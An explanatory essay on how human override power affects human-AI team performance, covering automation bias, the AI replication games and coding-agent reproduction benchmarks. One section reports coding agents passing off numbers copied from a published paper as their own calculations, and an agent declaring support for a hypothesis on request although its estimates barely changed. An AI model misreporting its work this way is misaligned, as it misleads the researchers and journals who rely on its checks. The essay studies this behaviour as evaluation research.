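# How human discretion affects team performance when AI takes over decisions

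## What human discretion is and how its effect is measured

An organisation that hands decisions to an AI system has to settle how far its staff may depart from them. For example, a homelessness service might use software to assign each household, based on its file, to either an emergency shelter or transitional housing, which does more to steady a family's life but is much scarcer. If a caseworker who has met a family thinks its assignment is wrong, the service's manager has to decide whether the caseworker may change it.

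Human discretion is a person's freedom to decide differently from what the AI system recommends or would do. An override is a single use of that freedom, in which the person replaces the AI's decision with their own. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this choice with homelessness services in mind and gives the classic reason for allowing overrides: front-line workers know things about a case that the rule doesn't take into account. For instance, a caseworker may have heard that a mother starts a job next week on the other side of town. If the software never received that fact, it is private information. The reason for forbidding overrides is that when the software is right more often than the caseworkers, many of their corrections will spoil a good decision.

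### Degrees of discretion

People may decide alone, decide with advice from an AI, or let the AI decide while keeping the power to override it. The AI may also decide while people can only watch, or decide alone. A person has the last word with both advice and override power, but if that person does nothing, the AI's advice has no effect, whereas a decision it makes subject to override goes ahead.

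Engineers have been drawing up scales of this kind for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, through the levels used for self-driving cars, to a five-level scale for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) present that last scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* and name each level after the role left to the user. An operator directs everything and calls on the agent when needed. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences but may have no way to take control or edit the output. An approver gives or withholds approval in certain risky situations, and an observer only monitors. A consultant who spends all day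 sending comments to an agent can therefore feel very involved and still be unable to change any result directly.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Designers can require even a very capable agent to ask before every action. In principle, researchers can therefore measure the effect of human discretion by keeping the same AI, changing what people may do, and comparing the results.

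The official level of human discretion can be misleading. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026) describes how an organisation can drift from work that a person directs with AI help to work that the AI drives, while titles, committees and sign-offs stay the same. The paper offers a conceptual framework and no data on how often this happens, but such drift makes discretion harder to measure, because a study may record that "a human decides" where nobody has disagreed with the machine for months. Meaningful involvement requires the authority, information, time and skill to change the outcome, not just a signature.

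Researchers also use the same label for different kinds of team. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers on "human-AI teams" and found five distinct kinds. In one of the papers, a person and an AI use facial recognition to let staff into a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI fly a mission to take reconnaissance photographs. We can infer little about the second team's performance from the first's.

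### Four measures

Measurement starts with three performance scores on the same task and scale: H for people alone, A for the AI alone, and T for the two together. The capability gap is A − H, which is negative when people outperform the AI. The gain over people alone is T − H. Synergy is T minus the larger of A and H.

The value of discretion is performance when people may override the AI minus performance when they may not. It compares two rules rather than two kinds of decision-maker. If banning overrides only means that the AI's answer stands, the value of discretion is T − A, where T is the team's performance with overrides allowed and A is the AI's performance alone. This formula doesn't hold if the ban also changes something else, for example if staff who cannot override stop giving the AI good information.

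*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a pooled analysis of 106 experiments, compares two results from a single study. In one task people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and in the other they identified bird species in photographs. People alone got 55% of the reviews right, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. For the birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%.

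| Measure, in percentage points | Formula | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | A − H | 73 − 55 = 18 | 73 − 81 = −8 |
| Gain over people alone | T − H | 69 − 55 = 14 | 90 − 81 = 9 |
| Synergy | T − larger of A and H | 69 − 73 = −4 | 90 − 81 = 9 |
| Value of discretion, if the AI's answer would otherwise stand | T − A | 69 − 73 = −4 | 90 − 73 = 17 |

A travel site that compared its reviewers' new accuracy with their old accuracy would find a 14-point gain, but if it compared that new accuracy with the software's alone, it would find a 4-point loss. Which comparison is useful depends on what the site could do instead. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues accept the gain over people alone as the sensible measure. Where full automation is an option, synergy is the harder and fairer test. Average synergy was below zero in Vaccaro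 and colleagues' pooled results, and it still is in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date.

Positive synergy is also called complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as a yes-or-no property that a team has when its error is lower than both the person's and the AI's. They acknowledge that an unskilled person and a poor AI can meet this definition while still performing badly together, and that it ignores the time and effort the improvement took. Whether four points of extra accuracy are worthwhile may depend on whether each decision takes ten seconds longer or ten minutes longer.

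### Where the hotel figures come from

The hotel-review numbers come from an artificial test rather than a contest between people and a particular AI system. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each label 30 reviews as truthful or deceptive. One group worked unaided, another saw an AI's answer to every review, and a third saw the same answers plus, on ten of the reviews, a note giving the AI's accuracy on reviews of that type. Each group had about 25 people.

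Cabrera and colleagues used mock answers instead of a real AI so that they could fix the accuracy every participant saw. The answers were right for 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, 2 of 5 reviews shorter than 50 words, and 1 of 5 reviews with more than three exclamation marks, for a total of 22 out of 30, or 73%. They told participants that the AI was 90% accurate.

So the 18-point gap partly reflects a choice by the experimenters. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, an actual classifier did much better on reviews from the same collection, reaching 87% accuracy. Unaided people in that study reached 51%, barely better than chance, which would make the gap 36 points.

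The 69% almost certainly belongs to the group that saw notes on the AI's weak spots along with its answers. Cabrera and colleagues give a confidence interval of 6 to 22 points for that group's advantage over unaided people, and the midpoint, 14, is exactly the difference between 69 and 55. The 14-point gain therefore comes from the AI's answers and the notes together. People who saw the answers without notes gained less and did not do significantly better than people working alone. The 4-point shortfall against the AI is less certain than the 14-point gain, given how few people were in each group.

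### When an override helps

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 800 right. People override 100 decisions, fixing 40 errors and creating 60 new ones. The team therefore gets 800 + 40 − 60 = 780 decisions right, and the value of discretion is −2 percentage points.

The AI is wrong in 20% of all cases but in 40% of the cases these people chose to override, so they found its errors at twice the rate of random picking. Their overrides still reduced the number of right decisions. Let n be the number of overrides and q the share of them in which the AI was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, reversing a wrong answer makes it right and reversing a right answer makes it wrong, so the number of right decisions changes by nq − n(1 − q) = n(2q − 1). Overrides therefore help only if q is above one half, meaning that the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases people override.

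The threshold of one half assumes that fixing an error does as much good as creating one does harm. If fixing an error gains b and creating one loses c, overriding breaks even when the AI is wrong in a share c/(b + c) of the overridden cases. If b is three times c, the threshold falls to a quarter, and the same 100 overrides produce a net gain of 40 × 3 − 60 = 60 units. Vaccaro and colleagues make a related point about radiology and bail, where a person who prevents a few very harmful errors may be worth keeping even if average accuracy suffers. The threshold rises when there are more than two possible answers, because someone can correctly reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one. If people find the right replacement only half the time, and b and c are equal, the AI has to be wrong in more than two thirds of the overridden cases for overriding to produce a net gain.

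The notes in the hotel experiment gave participants an easy way to do better than the AI alone. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary reviews, but the notes flagged two kinds of review where it often failed, and it was wrong on 3 of the 5 short ones and 4 of the 5 excitable ones. A participant who accepted every answer on the ordinary reviews and reversed every answer on the flagged ones would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 out of 30 right, or 87%, which is 13 points higher than the AI alone. The participants actually did worse than the AI. Cabrera and colleagues found no significant improvement on the flagged reviews. They suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong on these reviews but still did not know whether to overrule it. The notes did help on the ordinary reviews, where people became more willing to accept the AI's answer.

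*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall from the loss from failing to tell its good answers from its bad ones. In a reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment, people who were told the AI's accuracy and people who were shown a heatmap explaining its answer had similar losses of the first kind, but those told the accuracy were better at distinguishing good answers from bad. The two losses need different remedies, and urging staff to "trust the system more" can only help with the first.

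Managers often have a count of overrides but no record of how they turned out, and the count is a poor substitute. In the model by Pokharel and colleagues, a caseworker can make a limited number of overrides over a period and sees how much each one would improve the outcome. The best policy is to override when the improvement exceeds a threshold, which is the value of saving the override for later. With two cases to go and one override left, the threshold is the average improvement expected from the last case. If half of all cases offer an improvement, and those improvements average 10 points, the threshold is 5 points. Pokharel and colleagues measure the value of discretion, which they call "discretionary value", as the expected outcome with overrides minus the outcome under the default rule. They prove, for a broad class of distributions, that the rate of overriding does not depend on how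 large the improvements are. If every improvement were a thousand times larger, the threshold would rise in proportion and the caseworker would override exactly as often.

The caseworker in this model never misjudges an improvement, so discretion in the model can never do harm. Real caseworkers can misjudge, and other things also affect their overrides. Pokharel and colleagues found that override rates in records from St. Louis peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Staffing and intake schedules might explain this pattern just as well as careful rationing would.

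### Automation bias

Some useful overrides never happen because people have stopped checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

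Skitka tested both on 80 students who monitored a simulated flight, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

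Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, against 83.7 for those without it. People can therefore show automation bias and still do better than people working without an aid. A device that always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, so the students' judgement added less than one correct response per 100 events. They responded correctly to between five and six events on which the aid had failed, but responded wrongly or not at all to about five on which it was right.

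Counting how often people accept wrong outputs overstates the bias, since some people would have made the same mistake unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with computer aids, describes a stricter measure that counts only the cases in which someone first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. This requires recording people's own answers before they see the AI's. Comparing groups can reveal the same effect less directly. In the bird task, people who saw the AI's answers without notes did worse on one pair of similar woodpeckers than people who had no AI.

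### Why a gap moves over time

A firm's measured capability gap can grow from 10 points one year to 20 the next even if the AI hasn't improved. To see why, sort the cases into types, and let w be a type's share of the caseload. The gap is then the sum of w × (A − H) over all the types, with A and H now standing for accuracy on each type. A changes when the supplier updates the AI, H changes when people gain skill through practice or lose it through disuse, and w changes when the mix of cases does. Nothing else in the sum can change.

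Changes in the mix of cases are the easiest to overlook, because organisations cause them on purpose. Case allocation means giving some cases to the AI alone and others to people. For example, a firm might have 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones. Its staff get 95% of the easy cases right and 70% of the hard ones, while the AI gets 96% and 66%. Each would get 900 of the 1,000 cases right, so they are equally accurate overall. If the firm then sends the easy cases to the AI and the hard ones to its staff, the monthly report will show the AI at 96% and the staff at 70%. This apparent gap of 26 points arises even though nobody's ability has changed and the staff are better than the AI at the hard cases.

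People can also change quickly. In the hotel experiment, the accuracy of those who saw the notes rose by about 0.6 of a point with each review, or about 18 points between the first review and the thirtieth. The AI's accuracy was fixed by design. Participants were learning to work with the AI, so this changed T, not H. A ten-minute trial could therefore give quite a different value for discretion than a year of use.

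*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) shows how much work it takes to separate such causes in a functioning company. Output per software developer there roughly doubled after management ordered a doubling. The study divides the increase into a one-time jump when developers adopted AI, a gain from accumulated use, and a remainder that it attributes to the order. It also looks for jumps when new models came out, and tests that method with an invented release in August 2025, when no model was launched. If output had also jumped at the invented release, any jumps at real releases might only reflect a general upward trend. Even so, cause and effect are hard to tell apart, because developers who ship more also accumulate more AI-written code.

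A repeated measurement can avoid much of this if it holds the right things fixed. Ferrario and colleagues count repeated trials as the same process only when the task, the AI and the way people consult it stay the same, and they note that little is known about how well complementarity persists as the AI is updated and people learn. Researchers can isolate a change in the AI by running the old and new versions on the same cases and scoring them by the same standard. They can isolate a change in skill by testing the same people without the AI, under the same time limit, on fresh cases of matched difficulty, since people may remember the answers to cases they have seen before. A comparison group that never used the AI helps show whether the AI contributed to the change. Researchers can keep case allocation from distorting the result by drawing the test cases at random from the whole caseload,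 including those that normally go straight to the AI.

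## Checking published research: human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams

Many journals require researchers who publish quantitative studies to share their data and analysis code. Other researchers can then rerun the code to check whether it produces the numbers in the article. This is called computational reproduction. It can take hours, because the code may point to folders on the original researcher's laptop or need software that has since changed.

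In 2024 the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research, ran an experiment on how much of this work ChatGPT could do. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Every team in these "AI replication games" had the same three tasks, but some could use their own judgement and others had to leave almost everything to ChatGPT.

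### How the games worked

The institute held seven one-day events between February and November 2024, the first a pilot in Toronto. It randomly sorted 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, into 103 teams of about three people and randomly assigned each team to one of three groups. The 33 human-only teams could not use AI. The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked. The 35 AI-led teams had to do the work through ChatGPT. Both groups with AI had paid accounts, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 and later GPT-4o, and took an hour of training.

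Each team started at nine in the morning and had seven hours to work on an article from a leading journal in economics, political science or psychology, using the article's data and code. The first task was to reproduce a few results that the organisers had chosen. The organisers had already reproduced these with small changes such as correcting file paths.

The second task was to find errors in the code or data. The organisers had chosen articles that they knew contained errors not yet made public. They counted an error as major if it could in theory affect the article's claims, for example by changing a variable in the analysis, and as minor otherwise. The third task was to propose and run two robustness checks, which are extra calculations that test whether a finding still holds after a reasonable change of method. A good check had to be clear, feasible, new and relevant to the credibility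 of the original method.

Members of an AI-led team were forbidden to read the article or look at its code or data. They uploaded all of it to ChatGPT, as far as the files allowed, then wrote their own prompts and could ask for a summary of the article. ChatGPT first had to try the analysis in its built-in environment for running Python code. If that failed, the team could use the statistics programs R or Stata on its own computers, but could run only code that ChatGPT had supplied. Without ChatGPT's help, team members could fix only file paths and the set-up of their own computers. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, they were close to consultants.

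The organisers could not enforce these rules and relied on the teams' honesty. They offered every participant co-authorship whatever the result, which removed one reason to cheat but may have led some teams to try less hard.

### Results by arm

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% (31 of 33) | 91% (32 of 35) | 37% (13 of 35) |
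| Average minutes to reproduction, where it succeeded | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Proposed two good checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran at least one good check | 94% | 94% | 57% |
| Ran two good checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

Human-only and AI-assisted teams did about equally well on everything except major errors. The AI-led teams did much worse on reproduction, and their average of 180 minutes makes them look better than they were because it leaves out the 22 teams that spent time on the task and got no result. Six AI-led teams proposed no good robustness check, mostly because their proposals were unclear or repeated an analysis that the original authors had already run. People who may not read the article can easily repeat its analyses.

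Human-only teams scored 94% on reproduction (H) and AI-assisted teams scored 91% (T), a difference of 3 percentage points that could easily be chance. AI-assisted teams also found about one fewer major error per team. The score for AI alone (A) is missing because no arm had ChatGPT working by itself. Even so, synergy on reproduction can't be higher than −3 points, because H is 3 points above T.

The AI-led score is a poor stand-in for A. People in those teams still chose the prompts, which may have helped or hindered ChatGPT, and they had lost far more than the power to override it. Using the score anyway gives a capability gap on reproduction of 37 − 94 = −57 points. The value of discretion is then 91 − 37 = 54 points, plus about half a major error per team.

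### Why AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors

AI-assisted teams were free to ignore ChatGPT, so if access to it really reduced the number of major errors they found, it must have done so by changing how they worked.

The difference could also be partly luck. The number of major errors found varied widely between teams, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 around the human-only average of 1.70, so a few very successful teams could have raised that average. A simple comparison of the two averages is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evidence is stronger when Brodeur and colleagues adjust for the event, the software and the team members' seniority, which gives an estimated shortfall of 1.02 errors (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74). Much of that shortfall is due to the human-only teams working in Stata, which found significantly more major errors than any other group.

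The obvious explanation is that people using ChatGPT relied on it too much. In their January 2025 working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur and his co-authors suggested that AI-assisted teams might be following ChatGPT's suggestions without looking for more information. This would be automation bias, specifically an omission error like those in Skitka's flight simulator.

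The working paper gave some support to the idea that heavier use of ChatGPT made teams worse at finding errors. Among its AI-assisted teams, those that sent fewer prompts found more errors. In the published article, the teams that sent fewer prompts found fewer errors, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The games therefore give no good evidence for the idea.

The error counts also changed between the two versions. In the working paper, human-only teams found an average of 1.42 minor errors and AI-assisted teams 0.94. In the published article, AI-assisted teams found more, 1.40 to 1.00. In both versions, human-only teams found the most major errors, followed by AI-assisted and then AI-led teams (1.36, 0.63 and 0.23 in the working paper), so this ranking is more trustworthy than any of the games' results on minor errors.

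The published article also reports that AI-assisted teams found as many data preparation errors as human-only teams. They found about 0.6 fewer errors in the regression analysis, which estimates how one variable changes with another, though this difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.072). A typical regression error is a control variable that the paper being checked mentions but its code leaves out, and spotting it requires comparing the two. People who have to get the code running themselves may read it more closely than people who can paste an error message into ChatGPT, and so notice such omissions. This is a guess, but it would explain why AI-assisted teams did as well as human-only teams at reproducing results but found fewer major errors.

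Effort might explain it too. Brodeur and colleagues point out that researchers who take pride in their coding may have tried harder when they had no AI, while others may have left part of the responsibility to ChatGPT. An employer would care about either effect but would need to respond differently, because better training in how to question ChatGPT's answers wouldn't help a team that had stopped looking for errors.

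Human-only teams weren't thorough either. Across all three groups, the average team missed about 85% of the known errors. Compared with human-only teams, AI-assisted teams missed about 4 percentage points more, a difference that could well be zero, and AI-led teams missed 15 points more. AI-led teams were not significantly more likely to report errors that weren't there.

In April 2025 the organisers interviewed 25 participants in six focus groups. The participants already knew the main results, so their accounts can illustrate an explanation but do little to confirm it. Members of AI-assisted teams described giving ChatGPT small jobs, such as writing routine code or finding files, while keeping control of the ideas. Members of AI-led teams, who had to hand over whole stages of the analysis, described made-up lines of reasoning, long rounds of debugging, and a chat in which earlier material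 was lost when it grew too long.

AI-assisted participants also said that ChatGPT had sped them up, but their teams took 11 minutes longer on average than human-only teams, a difference that was not statistically significant. The medians in the working paper may explain the mismatch. The median time was 72 minutes for AI-assisted teams and 78 for human-only teams, but a few AI-assisted teams took almost the whole day, which raised their average. ChatGPT may therefore have saved most teams a few minutes while slowing some down by hours.

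### How the gap moved between events

ChatGPT went through six versions between the training for the pilot in February and the last event in November, so Brodeur and colleagues compared the reproduction rates of human-only and AI-led teams event by event. AI-led teams trailed by over 50 percentage points at most events. They did not catch up over the first five events, though the gap was slightly narrower at the last one. In the working paper, the gap was about 50 points at both the first event and the last.

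A slight narrowing means very little because the 103 teams were spread over seven events and three arms, leaving about five teams per arm at each event. One more success would raise an arm's reproduction rate at that event by about 20 points.

A large and steady narrowing would also have been hard to interpret. People who came in November had a newer version of ChatGPT than those who came in February, and nine more months to get used to such tools in their own work. Nobody took part twice, so the organisers could not see whether the same person did better with a later version. The articles also changed between events, with twelve used over the year, and the organisers supplied screenshots of the target tables only after the pilot. They would have had to give some November teams the February version and the same article to isolate the effect of the model, and compare new users with experienced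 ones on a single version to isolate the effect of practice.

The AI-led arm has a similar problem, because it took away people's judgement and also made them work through an awkward tool. The articles' code was in Stata or R, but ChatGPT's environment ran Python, so ChatGPT had to translate the analysis or hand code back for the team to run. The organisers had needed only small changes to run the original code. A human-only team could correct a folder path and press "run", whereas an AI-led team had to get ChatGPT to understand a folder structure that the team was not supposed to look at.

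We can't tell from the games how much of the 54-point difference between AI-assisted and AI-led teams came from each cause. It would have helped separate the causes to include an arm in which ChatGPT could run Stata and R directly, with people still barred from the files, and another with no people. Brodeur and colleagues treat 37% as a lower bound on what AI could do alone.

### What coding agents can now reproduce

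The journal version of the study appeared in June 2026, a year and a half after the last event. By then researchers were testing coding agents, which can open files, install software, and run and fix code without a person relaying messages. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduced SocSci-Repro-Bench, a test of 221 tasks built from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. A typical task is to find a particular coefficient or identify which of several measures has the largest effect in a figure.

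They tested two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex. The agents had each paper's data and code, with names and titles removed, but not the paper itself. They had no web search and no human help. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex 62.1%, averaged over three runs. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, compared with 35.8% for Codex.

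Much of the difference between Codex and Claude Code came from setup problems that also slow people down. Codex often stopped when software packages were missing or file paths existed only on the original author's computer. It produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks, while Claude Code always produced one. Codex had these failures despite extra instructions on fixing such problems, which it was given because it scored only 47.2% with the same prompt as Claude Code. An organisation asking whether AI can do this work therefore needs to specify which agent it would use and how it would set it up.

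The agents' scores probably don't come from remembering the published papers. Claude Code correctly named the title, authors, journal and year for only 11.1% of the papers, and it did no worse on papers that appeared after its training data ended. But on the social science part of CORE-Bench, an older test of the same kind, hiding titles and authors lowered Claude Code's score from 100% to 88.9% of tasks and Codex's from 100% to 76.5%.

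Claude Code's 78% and the games' 37% measure different things, so they don't show that AI has closed most of the gap with people. The benchmark includes many questions with short answers, 29 of them just yes or no, and its instructions specified which scripts the agents should run and which to skip. Unlike the games, it has no economics papers, and it includes papers with Python code, on which Claude Code made no mistakes. Claude Code got everything right on 71.4% of the papers with only Stata code, but there were just seven of them.

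Both tests used results that someone had already reproduced, so neither shows how well an agent would check the papers a journal ordinarily receives. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), another benchmark for research agents, criticises existing tests for relying on fully reproducible papers. SocSci-Repro-Bench includes only ten tasks that are impossible because data are missing.

The benchmark also has no human participants, so it measures only A. The games measured only H, so neither source gives a true capability gap. The benchmark's tasks don't include finding coding errors or proposing robustness checks, so it can't show whether an agent would have found the major errors that AI-assisted teams missed.

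Even so, an agent with no human guidance can now get most of these papers entirely right. This suggests that the AI-led teams failed at reproduction mainly because of the limits of ChatGPT in 2024, rather than because running somebody else's code needs much human judgement. Both the model and the chat interface were limiting. The best agent on CORE-Bench in 2024 used GPT-4o and was built to work without people, but it solved only 19% of the benchmark's hardest tasks.

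The best way to settle the matter would be to run the games again with AI-assisted and AI-led teams, but nobody appears to have done so. The Institute for Replication still runs its ordinary replication games. ZBW's *Dublin Replication Games at UCD and the EEA-ESEM 2026* lists one in Dublin in August 2026, a one-day event for checking published studies.

### Writing the code from the paper's description

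The games and SocSci-Repro-Bench both supplied the original code, but Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) withheld it in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. They used 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had already reproduced in full. One AI model described each paper's methods, without any results, and copied its tables with the numbers blanked out. An agent then received these and the data, and had to write its own code to fill in the tables.

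The agents usually got the direction of an effect right. Depending on the agent, 75% to 91% of the coefficients they produced had the same sign as the original. Always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%, not far below the weakest agent. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in the open-source agent program OpenCode, also came close on size, with more than 80% of its coefficients falling within the original's 95% confidence interval. These figures exclude coefficients that an agent failed to produce, which made up 14% of the total for the best agent.

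Whole papers were harder. Kohler and colleagues graded every number by its distance from the original, with an A for anything within 2% and a B for anything within 20%, and averaged the grades for each paper. No agent got an A on more than about a fifth of the papers, or an A or B on more than 63%. When the same agent did the same paper again, 25% to 32% of the pairs of coefficients differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors, the distance from the original estimate to the edge of its 95% confidence interval.

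An AI model traced the discrepancies and attributed the largest share to papers that described their methods incompletely or wrongly. People who audited a sample confirmed only 33 of 49 such attributions, so the exact shares are uncertain. In one clear case, a paper didn't say that its data coded Democrats as 200. Claude Code assumed 100 and got a C on the affected table, while GPT-5.4 guessed 200 and got a B.

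Only the original authors knew what that code meant. Letting a person override the agent would only help if that person knew it too, since a human checker with the same description and data would also have had to guess. The missing piece was a line of documentation, which the original code supplies.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found the same pattern in a single paper on immigration and support for social policy. They had newer versions of Claude Code and Codex try to reproduce 72 of the paper's coefficients with varying amounts of information. With the original code, both agents matched all 72. With only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the sign and statistical significance right for 68.6% and Codex for 77.8%, but they almost never reproduced the exact figures. The description left out some choices, including how to treat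 people who hadn't stated their income.

### When the instruction asks for a particular answer

A person who isn't allowed to intervene in an analysis can still influence it by deciding what the agent sees and how to word the request. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested both. In one version of their benchmark, they gave the agent the published paper along with the data and code. In another, they also asked the agent to try other defensible methods and choose the results closest to the published ones.

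| What the agent had (scores for Claude Code / Codex) | All 221 tasks | Papers with every task right | The 10 impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% / 62.1% | 78.0% / 35.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Data, code and the paper | 94.5% / 65.4% | 80.4% / 41.4% | 63.3% / 90.0% |
| Data, code, the paper and the nudge | 94.1% / 74.1% | 79.6% / 44.4% | 70.0% / 60.0% |

The paper and the nudge did not seem to harm overall scores, and Codex's rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, largely because it stopped giving up when something went wrong. But the agents did worse on the ten tasks where the data were missing and the right answer was to report this. Both agents got all ten right in every run without the paper, but when they had it, they sometimes gave a number from it as if they had calculated it.

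Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the lower scores on these tasks under the nudge to the nudge itself. That is fair for Codex, whose score dropped from 90.0% with the paper alone to 60.0% when they added the nudge. But Claude Code's score had already fallen to 63.3% with the paper alone and was slightly higher with the nudge, so the harm in its case came from seeing the published answers. These percentages are based on only ten tasks and three runs, so a difference of 6.7 points is two answers out of 30. Kohler and colleagues had the same problem while developing their system. Agents that could see the results often copied them, so the final version hid the results.

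The companion study on immigration shows that an instruction can also change the conclusion an agent draws from its estimates. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked agents to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human research teams had already analysed. Each agent chose its own methods, calculated a set of estimates and said whether they supported the hypothesis. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared support rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. In a sound analysis, the analyst sets a rule in advance, for example that four of six estimates must be negative and significant, and then applies it. Under the new prompt, Claude Code tended to leave out such a rule.

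The study also tried a subtler prompt, which gave the agent the views of a researcher opposed to immigration. This changed the methods the agents chose but not their average estimates or their conclusions. In the human teams, however, researchers' prior views correlated with their estimates. A background opinion therefore swayed the agents less than it swayed people, although at least one agent was very easily swayed by a direct request.

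This matters for the most practical use Brodeur and colleagues see for AI in this field, a cheap first check. They estimate that reproducing a study costs about $365 on average across ten leading economics journals. A journal could have an agent try to reproduce every paper and send people only the ones it fails to reproduce, which is a form of case allocation. If the agent succeeded on 37% of papers, the journal would save about $135 per paper, before the cost of the AI.

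The saving depends on the agent's successes being real. If the agent copies a number from the article, the paper counts as reproduced and no person looks at it. A journal can guard against this by withholding the article from the agent and having a separate program compare the agent's output with the published tables. It can also have people recheck a random sample of the papers that passed. Someone still has to look for errors in the code, because a matching number shows only that the code does what it did before. In the games, finding errors in code was the only task where people without AI did clearly better than people with it.

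## Bail: judges who may overrule a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require a cash deposit (cash bail), or refuse release. Defendants who can't raise the money stay in jail, so high cash bail often has the same effect as refusing release.

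Dozens of American courts give judges a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Researchers call these outcomes pretrial misconduct. Most of the scores are simple sums of points for things like age and criminal record, and they come with a recommendation to release or detain. An override here means detaining someone the tool recommended releasing, or the reverse.

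In the influential paper *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors found that an algorithm could predict misconduct substantially better than judges working alone. But most courts that use a risk score show it to a judge who makes the decision, and that judge may know something the score leaves out. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether judges who can overrule a score do better than the score would alone.

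### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the replication games, the organisers knew whether a team had reproduced a result. A court finds out whether a defendant comes back and stays out of trouble only if the judge releases that person, so nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this as the selective labels problem, in which the data come from the decisions that researchers want to evaluate.

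Suppose 1,000 defendants have low risk scores, so the algorithm would release all of them, and 150 of them would commit misconduct if released. A judge releases 800 and detains 200. The table shows what happens if the judge is good or bad at choosing whom to detain.

| | Good judge | Bad judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detained defendants who would have committed misconduct | 70 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Released defendants who commit misconduct | 80 of 800 (10%) | 140 of 800 (17.5%) |
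| True rate if all 1,000 went free | 15% | 15% |

An analyst who has only the court's records can score the algorithm only on the 800 people the judge released. Scored this way, the algorithm always gets the same rate as the judge, 10% in the first court and 17.5% in the second, even though the first judge is much better than the algorithm and the second is worse.

Comparisons between judges and the algorithm can depend almost entirely on how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which no one can observe. When Angelova and colleagues assumed that all of them would have behaved well, and then that all would have behaved badly, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

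They narrowed this range using the court's system for assigning cases. The court ran day and night with about 60 judges on rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. About the same share of each judge's low-score defendants should therefore commit misconduct if released. If one judge releases nearly all low-score defendants, that judge's records show the share for every judge.

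When no judge releases everyone, researchers can estimate the misconduct rate at full release by extending the trend across judges. For example, if judges who release 80% of low-score defendants see 13% of them commit misconduct, and judges who release 90% see 14%, a straight line reaches 15% at full release. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) had used near-random assignment in a similar way to estimate misconduct risk by race in New York City.

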